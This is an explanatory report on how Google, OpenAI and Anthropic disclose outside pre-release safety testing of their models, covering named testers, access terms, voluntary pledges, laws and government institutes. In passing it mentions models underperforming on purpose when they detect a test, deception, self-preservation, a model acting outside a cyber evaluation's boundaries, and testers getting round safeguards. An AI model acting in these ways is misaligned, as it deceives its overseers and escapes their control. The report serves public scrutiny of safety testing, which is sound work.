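# How Google, OpenAI and Anthropic report outside safety testing before release

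## Outside testing before release and what the companies promised

Before an AI company releases a large new model, it tests the model for safety, and it often lets organisations that it does not own test the model as well. These outside testers look for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks or planning a biological attack. They also look for weak safeguards, such as refusals that a determined user can talk the model out of. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which make the Gemini, GPT and Claude models, all use outside testers, but they differ in how much they tell the public about it. Most of what they do tell appears in safety reports, the documents in which a developer describes its safety tests of a model. (The companies title these model cards, system cards, technical reports or framework reports.)

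The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Among the non-profits, METR measures how long a task a model can complete on its own, and SecureBio works on biological risks. Security companies such as Irregular do similar work commercially. Developers also bring in individual specialists, such as biologists who judge how much a model's advice would help someone in a laboratory.

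### From invitation to publication

Much of what the public knows about how such a test runs comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), a blog post with excerpts from the company's contracts. The developer first chooses whom to invite. Google picks civil society and commercial groups for their expertise in a field, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices. The developer and the testers then agree on a contract. OpenAI's testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company offers all of them money or free use of its models, which some turn down. OpenAI says that payment never depends on the result.

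Next the tester gets access to the model, and the kind of access determines how much the test can reveal. Before release, the tester often works on a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during development, which may differ from the version the public later receives. With black-box access, the tester can send inputs and read outputs but cannot inspect the model's internals. The developer can also switch off the safety filters, which are separate systems that block harmful inputs or outputs while the model runs. It can also supply a helpful-only model, a version trained to answer every request, so that the tester can see what the model could do if someone got round its refusals.

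Some testers also see the chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before its answer. OpenAI let several organisations see it during its work on GPT-5 so they could catch a model underperforming on purpose when it detects a test. Another common condition is zero data retention, which means the developer does not store the tester's inputs or the model's outputs. This keeps the tester's methods and questions private, which matters if the tester wants to reuse them on the next model.

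Giving outside testers deep access also carries risks. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside partners had found incidents in which a model acted outside the intended boundaries of a cyber evaluation. Some cyber evaluations use lowered safeguards to measure underlying capability, and OpenAI attributed the incidents to the test set-ups combined with the growing abilities of recent models.

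Outside testing takes several forms. In an independent evaluation, the outside team uses its own methods to assess one capability. For GPT-5, the capabilities assessed this way included working autonomously for long periods, deception, planning laboratory experiments and offensive hacking.

Sometimes outsiders review the developer's method instead of running the model. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download and retrain. Its own staff tried to retrain gpt-oss into something dangerous, to see whether a malicious user could. Because few outside groups have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, OpenAI shared its evaluation records and methods with outside reviewers over several weeks. It changed the procedure in response to some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others.

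Individual experts work less formally. For both GPT-5 and an earlier product, ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI gave a panel of them a helpful-only model and asked them to try their own biological scenarios. The experts scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI distinguishes this from red teaming, in which people try to break specific safeguards.

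The tester then reports to the developer. Google (2025) told the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, in a questionnaire that results from outside groups go periodically to its internal team and governance groups. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to the Future of Life Institute, Google's own experts took the outside testers' raw data and analyses, rated the severity of the harms and wrote the reports. The developer can therefore control how the findings are reported even when the testing method is independent.

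The developer decides whether to release a model. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which sets out how Google handles severe risks, allows the release of a model that has reached one of its danger thresholds only after an internal governance function has judged the remaining risk acceptable. Outside testers supply evidence for that judgement but cannot veto it. The developer publishes the test results last, usually as a summary in its safety report. Some testers also publish their own reports, though OpenAI reviews and approves such reports first.

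### Why companies invite outsiders, and why they may not name them

A company's own staff built the model and usually wrote the tests, so they are likely to look for the failures they already expect. OpenAI says it invites outside testers partly for this reason, to protect against blind spots and "self-confirmation". The company also has a conflict of interest, because a bad finding can delay a launch and reduce revenue. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that without outside evaluation, the company that built a model is also the main judge of its safety. Outside testers do not remove this conflict entirely, because the developer picks them, often pays them, and can leave them out next time.

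A developer may have decent reasons to withhold a tester's name or findings. Details of a working attack on the safeguards would help other attackers, and a precise account of the information a model can give about pathogens could itself be dangerous. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants developers to have time to fix what assessors find before publication, and the right to request redactions. Developers may also want to protect commercial secrets. In the contract excerpts OpenAI published, confidential information includes the agreement's terms and any work the tester produced with an unreleased model. A tester may also prefer to stay anonymous, for instance if it does sensitive work for a government.

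All of these reasons have limits. Security concerns can justify withholding a method of attack, but they less clearly justify withholding how many organisations tested a model and how long each spent testing it.

### The voluntary promises

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, made a set of commitments at the White House. They promised "internal and external security testing of their AI systems before their release", with independent experts doing part of the work. The promise did not cover how many outside testers there would be, what access they would have, or who would be told the results.

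The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the three companies signed at the Seoul summit of May 2024, dealt with disclosure more directly. Signatories agreed to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate" when they assess risk. They also agreed to explain "how, if at all, external actors" such as governments, civil society and academics take part in that assessment. The words "if at all" matter a good deal. A company that used no outsiders could keep this promise by announcing the fact, whereas a company that used ten and explained nothing would break it. (Critics later accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the accusation remains in dispute.)

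These documents use "external" for more than one kind of testing. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) lists external penetration testing, in which hired specialists try to break into a company's systems. This protects the company's secrets and is separate from testing what a model can do.

Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 encouraging developers to give the US government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days. Fortune (2026) reported that all three companies welcomed the order. The review framework behind it was still confidential in September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president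 to publish it.

Then, on 29 September, the heads of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories agreed to four layers of control, one of which involves outsiders. Each company must work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. A company could satisfy this clause with an audit of its monitoring systems and no outside test of its next model's capabilities. The clause sets no date for the assessment relative to a model's release, and the findings go to a committee of the company's board. The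 accord also does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard.

Anthropic and OpenAI made a stronger promise the same month. Anthropic pledged to host embedded evaluators, independent assessors who would work inside the company with the access of an employee. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI then published its priorities for outside assessors, and Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* lists the four areas:

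- safety cases, which are structured arguments that a given activity is safe enough
- safeguards
- dangerous capabilities
- critical incidents in which a model acted against its developers' intentions

A pilot followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the assessors as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They can see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems as each evaluation requires, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI presented the pilot as support for its commitments under the accord. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot and the choice of assessors but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI's wording supports his argument, since the company offers assessors "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use.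 The first assessments also concentrate on models during training and internal use, so they supplement testing before release rather than replace it.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act binds companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe. Its Code of Practice is voluntary, and signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies. OpenAI signed in the summer of 2025, as CIO Dive notes, and so did Google and Anthropic.

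The Code contains the firmest duty on outside testing that any of the three companies has accepted. In the Future of Life Institute's paraphrase of Appendices 3.4 and 3.5, signatories must ensure that qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, which roughly means severe harm on a large scale. A company may skip this evaluation if the model is already proven comparably safe, or if the company cannot secure suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts.

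When outsiders test a model, the company must give them adequate time, computing power and information, including past test results. It must also give them adequate access, which can mean seeing the model's chain of thought, using the version with the fewest safeguards, or examining the model's internal activity as it computes an answer. This goes well beyond black-box access. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and outputs without their express permission.

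The effect of this duty depends on how companies read the exceptions. Successive models in one family resemble each other, so a developer could argue that the new one is about as safe as the last. A developer could also argue that it made "reasonable efforts" but found no qualified tester, since few organisations can do this work. The Institute's paraphrase of the duty includes no requirement to name the testers publicly.

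California's law requires developers to disclose outside testing but does not require them to have it done. The Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to a summary by TensorFeed. Before deploying a model, these developers must publish a transparency report that summarizes their assessment of catastrophic risk and the role of third-party evaluators. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so in the report. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

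Illinois may go further by introducing third-party audits. Its legislature had passed a bill to do so, which was awaiting the governor's signature in May 2026, CIO Dive reported.

### What the companies' own frameworks commit them to

Each of the three companies has also written its own rules for severe risks. Google's framework is based on critical capability levels (CCLs), at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless mitigated. In version 3.1, of April 2026, Google DeepMind promises to involve external parties "where required or appropriate". It qualifies its other references to outsiders in similar ways, saying that it "may engage" external actors, including governments, and will involve internal and external experts "as needed" when a model nears a CCL. If a model reaches a CCL and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google aims to share relevant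 information with the appropriate authorities.

The word "required" presumably refers to rules such as the EU Code, in which case the framework adds no new duties for Google. A researcher at GovAI, an AI governance think tank, made the related criticism in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the framework does not make clear when outside experts would come in, what role they would play and what information they would receive. Google was no firmer in its answers to the OECD a year earlier, where it wrote that it "may use additional external evaluators" if it needs their expertise to judge how close a model is to a CCL.

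OpenAI also leaves itself discretion, but it is more specific about when it will use outside testers. The 2023 beta version of its Preparedness Framework already assigned staff to coordinate third-party auditing. Under the current version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company works with outside evaluators when it judges that a launch warrants deeper testing and suitable testers are available. In its answers in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI wrote that it reports outside findings "where possible and relevant". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the Californian and European rules, lists consultation with external experts among the sources for risk assessments. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite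 Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

According to the same GovAI researcher, Anthropic has made the more specific promise. It will seek external review, under certain conditions, of its Risk Reports, which assess the risk from its models. A reviewer can find flaws in a report's argument without testing the model, so the promise does not guarantee an outside test of each new Claude model.

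Google's commitments are the most loosely worded of the three, but the phrase "where required or appropriate" might make the gap seem larger than it is, since none of the three frameworks guarantees that outsiders will test every flagship model before release. The companies' actions at particular launches are therefore better evidence than their earlier commitments.

### Matching the launches

A fair comparison has to match launches by period, because the rules and the customs of the industry changed quickly between 2025 and 2026.

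| Period | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring to early autumn 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Autumn 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |

The launches are not perfectly comparable. Gemini 2.5 Pro came out before the EU Code existed, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out weeks after it, so Google faced fewer written obligations in that first round. SB 53 applied only to the autumn 2026 launches. The models also differ in how dangerous their makers think they are. OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra in *Path to Astra* as its first model to meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and one would expect more outside testing of it than of an ordinary upgrade.

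Outsiders may have tested a model even if its safety report doesn't mention them. For example, Google told the OECD that "a government body" was among the outside groups that tested Gemini 1.5, but did not say which one. The Future of Life Institute drew on a survey of the companies as well as their published reports for its account of testing on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. If a developer gives the US government early access under the confidential framework of June 2026, the public may never hear of it.

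A company that says nothing about outside testing still falls short on disclosure, however much testing took place. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic promised in Seoul to explain how outsiders take part, and since January 2026 a large developer risks a penalty in California if its transparency report leaves out third-party evaluators.

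## Which outside testers each company names

In the first round of matched launches, from spring to early autumn 2025, OpenAI named nine outside testers for GPT-5, Anthropic named two for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google named none for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These counts come from the November 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's comparison, the fullest for that round. Some of the names may appear only in the companies' responses to the Institute's survey, not in their safety reports.

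Several terms recur in descriptions of what these organisations test. CBRN risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer requests it should refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page. Misalignment is behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions, such as a model acting to prevent its own shutdown. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested.

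| Launch | Outside tester named | What it tested |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | Unnamed groups tested autonomy, cybersecurity, CBRN and societal risk |
| GPT-5 | SecureBio | Biological risks |
| GPT-5 | Pattern Labs | Evading detection, simulated network attacks, finding and exploiting software flaws |
| GPT-5 | METR | Automating AI research, replicating without permission, sabotage |
| GPT-5 | Apollo Research | Covert and deceptive actions |
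| GPT-5 | Gray Swan | Prompt injections, jailbreaks for biological weapons |
| GPT-5 | FAR.AI | Biological jailbreaks, attacks on the system of safeguards |
| GPT-5 | CAISI | Cyber, biological and chemical capabilities, safeguards |
| GPT-5 | UK AISI | Cyber, biological and chemical capabilities, safeguards |
| GPT-5 | Microsoft AI Red Team | Frontier harms, content safety, psychosocial harms |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI | Misalignment, including self-preservation and evaluation awareness |
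| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Apollo Research | Misalignment, including strategic deception and evaluation awareness |
| Gemini 3 Pro | None in the overview or the CBRN part | Unnamed testers covered CBRN, among other risks |
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Unconfirmed | Sections on outside testing for CBRN, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation |
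| GPT-6 Astra | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

"Unconfirmed" means that there is no confirmed list of testers for the launch. The company may well have named some.

OpenAI's testers overlapped on several risks, which is useful because one team can find what another missed. SecureBio and both government institutes examined what GPT-5 could do in biology, and Gray Swan, FAR.AI and the same two institutes tested its safeguards. Anthropic's two testers both worked on misalignment, so the Future of Life Institute's list includes no outside tester for Claude Sonnet 4.5's hacking skills or knowledge of weapons. Google disclosed which risks outside testers examined in Gemini 2.5 Pro but did not name the testers.

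### How the 2025 count depends on who counts as a tester

Microsoft's AI Red Team is the most doubtful outside tester on OpenAI's list. Microsoft is one of OpenAI's largest investors and sells products built on its models, so it benefits when a launch goes smoothly. It counts as an outside tester if the definition excludes only organisations the developer owns. Excluding testers with a commercial stake in the result would reduce OpenAI's total to eight.

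Counting Gray Swan as a tester is also debatable, because the Future of Life Institute lists Gray Swan's Arena platform, where members of the public compete to break AI models. If the Arena is considered a venue rather than a tester, the total falls to seven.

Anthropic's total for Claude Sonnet 4.5 would instead be six named testers if it included four more firms. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) connects these firms with Anthropic's biology tests: Deloitte, Signature Science, SecureBio and Faculty.ai. For example, SecureBio is named on a virology test and on a test of whether a model can help someone get dangerous DNA past DNA manufacturers' screening. Faculty.ai is named on a set of short tasks in computational biology.

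Organisations that only wrote a test probably should not count as outside testers, because writing a test is different from running it. If Anthropic's own staff put SecureBio's questions to the model, then SecureBio supplied a good test but did not independently assess the model. A count that includes test writers mostly measures which tests are popular, and it would also add names to Google's list. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives the model's results on SecureBio's virology test and on LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions from the research organisation FutureHouse.

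Google named one tester, UK AISI, to the press rather than in a safety report. In August 2025, a Google DeepMind spokesperson said that UK AISI had tested Gemini 2.5.

| What to count | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every tester listed by name | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| The same list without Microsoft | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| The list plus Google's statement to the press | 1 | 9 | 2 |
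| The list plus firms tied to Anthropic's biology tests | 0 | 9 | 6 |

The three companies rank in the same order under all of these rules. OpenAI's lowest total, seven, is higher than Anthropic's highest. The order of Anthropic and Google is much less secure, since their totals can differ by only one name.

### How Google began to name its testers

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report. The campaign group PauseAI, which wants a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems, describes what followed in its *Open Letter Background Information*. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini told the news site TechCrunch that there was no model card because the company considered the release "experimental". Google published a model card on 16 April that did not mention outside testing. On 28 April, it added a mention of "third party external testers"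 but did not say who they were.

Google did not answer when journalists asked whether the British or the American government institute had evaluated Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025), although it had given earlier Gemini models to the British one. The detailed technical report was delayed partly because Google publishes one per model family and was waiting until the 2.5 series was generally available, according to its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated in May. When Google published the report, it described the outside testing but again did not name the testers.

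Google first named an outside tester of Gemini 2.5 in August 2025, five months after the model's first release and after British lawmakers had complained about the missing information. In a statement quoted in Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), a spokesperson said that Google's models undergo safety checks "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers" and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". The quoted statement did not include when UK AISI had received the model or which risks it had examined.

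Google also did not name the outside testers of its consumer Gemini app. The AI Agent Index, which catalogues what developers disclose about their AI agents, found that Google mentions red teaming by "external raters" for the app. The index's entry records the third parties as "mentioned, but not named".

For Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025, Google published more about the outside tests but still did not name the testers. It wrote that it worked with "a set of specialist independent groups", much as it had in its 2024 technical report on Gemini 1.5. In the sections on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, Google attributes the work to "the third party evaluator(s)", which leaves unclear whether one organisation or several did the testing in each field.

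The same document names one outside research group, Panoplia Laboratories, which ran a randomised trial of whether AI models help novices carry out laboratory work relevant to a biological threat. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Google DeepMind helped found, coordinated the trial and partly funded it. The trial used several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro but not Gemini 3 Pro, so Panoplia supplied background evidence for Google's assessment and should not be counted among Gemini 3 Pro's testers.

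Google named three outside testers for Gemini 3 on 11 December, about three weeks after the model card came out. The names are in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, a blog post by two Google DeepMind staff, Isaac and Larter (2025), mainly about a new research agreement with UK AISI. Near the end, Isaac and Larter write that Google works with "Apollo Research, Vaultis, Dreadnode and more" to test its models, including Gemini 3.

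The post improves on the safety report but gives little detail. Isaac and Larter do not link any of the three organisations to a particular risk, so readers cannot match them to the safety report's anonymous evaluators. The list is also incomplete, since it includes the words "and more". Isaac and Larter write that Google has worked with UK AISI since November 2023 to test Google's most capable models, which suggests that the institute tested Gemini 3 but does not confirm it.

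Google was more open about a different kind of test in August 2026. AVERI, a research institute that works on verifying claims about AI, evaluated Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, and published its own report. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI used unpublished prompts from a safety test made by the industry consortium MLCommons. The Singapore AI Safety Institute separately used its own private prompts to test for content that would be harmful in Singapore, and Google DeepMind itself described that evaluation.

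The two evaluations took place long after release, since Google had last updated the model's card in September 2025, so they do not add to the count of testers for a flagship launch. However, they kept the test questions and the model confidential even though the tester's identity was public. AVERI's prompts and Google's model weights entered a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment, only after both parties had approved the code that would run there. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade its results.

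### Whether the Gemini 4 Argon report names anyone

Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and published a safety report with it. According to Zvi's review, the report has 217 pages and the model card has 14. Zvi also quotes Google's reason for the longer report, that handling the risks responsibly requires "greater transparency and accountability to the public".

The contents list of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes sections called "Independent External Safety Testing" (page 19) and "Working with Other Third Parties" (page 20). It also lists sections on outside testing in the chapters on CBRN (page 30), cybersecurity (page 38) and harmful manipulation (page 52). Google may have given independent testers and other third parties separate sections to distinguish the two kinds of organisation that the Microsoft entry on OpenAI's list combines.

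It is unclear whether Google names the testers in these sections. The headings are weak evidence either way, because the Gemini 3 Pro report also had passages headed "External Safety Testing" and Google named nobody in the ones on CBRN. If the Argon report contains names, Google has moved them from blog posts and press statements into the report, where readers would look for them. If not, Google has described its outside testing at greater length but still left the testers' names out of the report.

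Google said in a post that it was "actively engaged in the U.S. government's voluntary process for pre-release model access", as quoted in The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. This statement does not identify an institute or establish that anyone in government ran a test.

Google has not released a newer flagship that might settle the question. In late November 2026, Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a dated list of the company's safety documents, still showed Gemini 4 Argon as the latest flagship, with a card updated on 13 October. The only later Gemini entry was for Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash.

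### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5

The outside testers of the other two autumn 2026 flagships are also unconfirmed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* post has sections on the model's cyber capabilities, the safeguards these require, resistance to abuse, and alignment and monitoring. None of the headings refers to outside testers, though OpenAI could easily mention them within the sections. A system card is the more natural place to list testers, both for this model and for Claude Opus 5.5.

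Four organisations will examine OpenAI from the inside in its pilot of embedded assessments. The pilot began after the release of GPT-6 Astra, so their participation is not evidence that they tested the model before release.

OpenAI and Anthropic may also have changed their practices since 2025. OpenAI has a strong record of naming testers from GPT-5, but a developer can change its practice from one launch to the next, as Google did.

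### How Google chooses testers and whether it explains their anonymity

Google gives reasonable but general reasons for choosing its testers. For Gemini 3 Pro, it wrote that it selects organisations for "their domain expertise and experience in conducting model evaluations", and that the groups define their own methods. The groups that tested Gemini 2.5 Pro also chose their own methods, and Google DeepMind paid them for their time, according to the Future of Life Institute.

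Google does not name the outside testers in its account of testing for Gemini 3 Pro and gives no reason for leaving them out. The Future of Life Institute records no reason for Gemini 2.5 Pro either. Some of the testers may have asked for anonymity because their work is sensitive.

This explanation doesn't work well for the testers that Google later named. The lists for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both name UK AISI and Apollo Research, so neither organisation objects in principle to publicity about its work with AI companies. UK AISI's work on GPT-5 covered chemical and biological capabilities, which are among the most sensitive subjects. Google itself named Apollo Research three weeks after publishing a safety report that referred only to unnamed groups. Perhaps Google's contracts with testers require their consent, and the consent took time. It's also possible that nobody at Google thought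 the names belonged in the report.

Few organisations can test frontier models well, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic use some of the same ones. At least two have worked with both OpenAI and Google, though a reader who saw only the 2025 safety reports might conclude that OpenAI had serious outside testers and Google had obscure ones.

### What naming is worth

Naming a tester lets readers judge its competence. For example, readers who learn that METR tested GPT-5's ability to automate AI research can look up METR's methods and earlier results. Google says it used groups with "domain expertise" without naming them, so readers have to take its word for that expertise.

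Naming testers also lets readers look for conflicts of interest. Readers can question whether Microsoft belongs on OpenAI's list only because OpenAI named it. Google's payments to its testers are probably harmless in themselves, since specialists rarely work for free, but readers cannot find out whether an anonymous tester depends on Google for most of its income or sells the company other services. Names do not reveal every such tie. OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessors include a section on conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", which presumably limit movement between the assessors and the company.

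The third and probably largest benefit of naming a tester is that it can give its own account. METR, for example, published a full report on GPT-5. UK AISI found a way round the safeguards of GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, after six hours of expert work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. OpenAI maintained that it had since dealt with the problem. Because the institute was named, readers could compare its finding with OpenAI's assurance and knew whom to ask about it.

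Google wrote in its safety report for Gemini 3 Pro that the outside evaluations "confirmed the effectiveness of the current approach" to assessing and reducing risk. The testers may well agree, but readers had no way to ask them when the report came out. A commenter on Zvi's review of the Gemini 3 safety documents argued at the time that known testers "should be able to confirm the basic facts that Google communicate" on the day of release, even if their detailed reports take longer. The testers could also confirm, the commenter argued, that they had seen nothing alarming enough to call for a delay.

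Naming a tester is useful, but it is not enough, because the tester may not be free to confirm anything. A journalist who called one of OpenAI's testers on launch day might get no comment because of the non-disclosure agreements. Still, a company that misdescribes a named organisation's work risks a public dispute with it, or at least the loss of a tester that is hard to replace. If the tester were anonymous, the public would not know that a dispute was possible.

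Readers can learn very little about how thorough a test was from the testers' names. The Future of Life Institute reports that at least one of the unnamed testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro had more than three weeks of continuous access before release, while none of GPT-5's nine named testers had more than three weeks. The number of named testers therefore measures disclosure and is a poor basis for ranking the companies' testing.

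A list of names can mislead readers in the company's favour. They may assume that a respected organisation on the list approved of the model, although it might have tested only one narrow capability and been worried by the results. They also cannot see which testers the company chose not to invite, or which ones refused its terms. OpenAI reduced the first problem for GPT-5 by listing what each organisation tested, so readers can see that Apollo Research looked for deception and did not vouch for the model's handling of biology.

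A company can withhold a tester's name at the tester's request and still give the total number of testers. Google did not give even a total in its overview of the outside testing of Gemini 3 Pro.

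## Testing by the British and American government institutes

Two of the nine testers that OpenAI named for GPT-5, UK AISI and CAISI, are government bodies. They are publicly funded, so they do not need a developer's fee, and their findings can reach ministers and security officials as well as the developer. But neither has the legal power to demand access to a model, so they see only what the companies agree to show them.

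UK AISI opened in November 2023. In April 2024 it announced an agreement with its American counterpart, then called the US AI Safety Institute, to test models jointly, share research and access to models, and exchange staff. The Trump administration renamed the American institute CAISI, and it has recently changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Most of its dealings with the three companies took place under the name CAISI.

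### What each company has signed

OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute in August 2024. These covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The institute, now called CAISI, announced an agreement with Google DeepMind 21 months later, on 5 May 2026, along with agreements with Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI.

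CAISI said the new agreements let it evaluate models before public release, assess them again afterward, and conduct research with the developers. Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Staff from other agencies may take part, and the work can happen in classified settings. CAISI also said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased.

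CAISI says the agreements "enable" evaluation before release, which is weaker than a promise by Google to submit every Gemini model or to wait for the results before launching. News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements continue in renegotiated form, so the three companies have probably been on similar terms since May 2026.

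The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, soon removed the official page describing Google's agreement and gave no explanation, according to a Reuters story in Republic World, *US Commerce Dept. Quietly Deletes AI Security Testing Deal*. Removing the page did not by itself cancel the agreement. People familiar with the matter later said that the White House had ordered the removal while it completed an executive order on AI, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

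Google's best-known agreement in Britain is a research memorandum that Google DeepMind and UK AISI signed in December 2025. It does not commit Google to give UK AISI the next Gemini before launch. Isaac and Larter list three research subjects: ways to monitor a model's chain of thought, the effects of AI on people's emotional wellbeing, and simulations of how AI might change economic work. Google agreed to share models, data and ideas for this research, and the two sides plan joint publications. Google and UK AISI began working together on testing two years before the memorandum, which Google describes as a broadening "from testing" to wider research.

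OpenAI's work with the two institutes also includes different kinds of testing. According to OpenAI, UK AISI began attacking the company's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. CAISI looked for security holes in OpenAI's agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, and found some by chaining exploits and combining methods from cybersecurity and machine learning. OpenAI says the work with CAISI is already benefiting the people who use these products. Finding holes in a product already in use is valuable, but it differs from examining a model before the company decides whether to release it.

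| Company | With the American institute | With UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Testing and research agreement, May 2026 | Testing since November 2023, research memorandum of December 2025 |
| OpenAI | Testing and research agreement, August 2024, since renegotiated | Testing since 2024 at the latest, date of any formal agreement unconfirmed |
| Anthropic | Testing and research agreement, August 2024, since renegotiated | Testing since 2025 at the latest, date of any formal agreement unconfirmed |

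On paper, then, Google was late in Washington and early in London.

### Launches with a confirmed government test

An agreement allows an institute to test a company's models, but the company may still launch a model that neither institute has seen. The strongest evidence that a model was tested is a statement naming it from the company, the institute or a government minister.

| Launch | Government tester | Who confirmed it |
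|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | UK AISI, timing unclear | Google |
| GPT-5 | UK AISI and CAISI | OpenAI |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI | Anthropic |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Unconfirmed | |
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 | Unconfirmed | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Unconfirmed | |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | UK AISI, and apparently CAISI | Anthropic for UK AISI, press reports for CAISI |
| GPT-5.6 | UK AISI | OpenAI |
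| GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI | UK AISI |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Unconfirmed | |
| Gemini 4 Argon | UK AISI | A British minister |

The entries for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are based on the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). GPT-5 is the only launch in the table for which a company confirmed tests by both institutes. Google commented on the testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro months after its first release, but its statement did not settle a dispute over when UK AISI had received the model.

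According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the safety reports on the 2026 models GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) and Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Anthropic) each list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. This is better evidence of testing than a name in a list of partners, since the institute must have had enough access to find something and the company was willing to publish it. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before the US government forced it offline.

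UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed in a September 2026 letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes the letter.

Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a speech at Imperial College London that UK AISI's scientists were evaluating several of the latest models, including Gemini 4 Argon, according to the Hindi-language newspaper Amar Ujala. The scientists were looking for dangers before the models went on wide release. Narayan also warned developers not to release a system whose risks they could not control.

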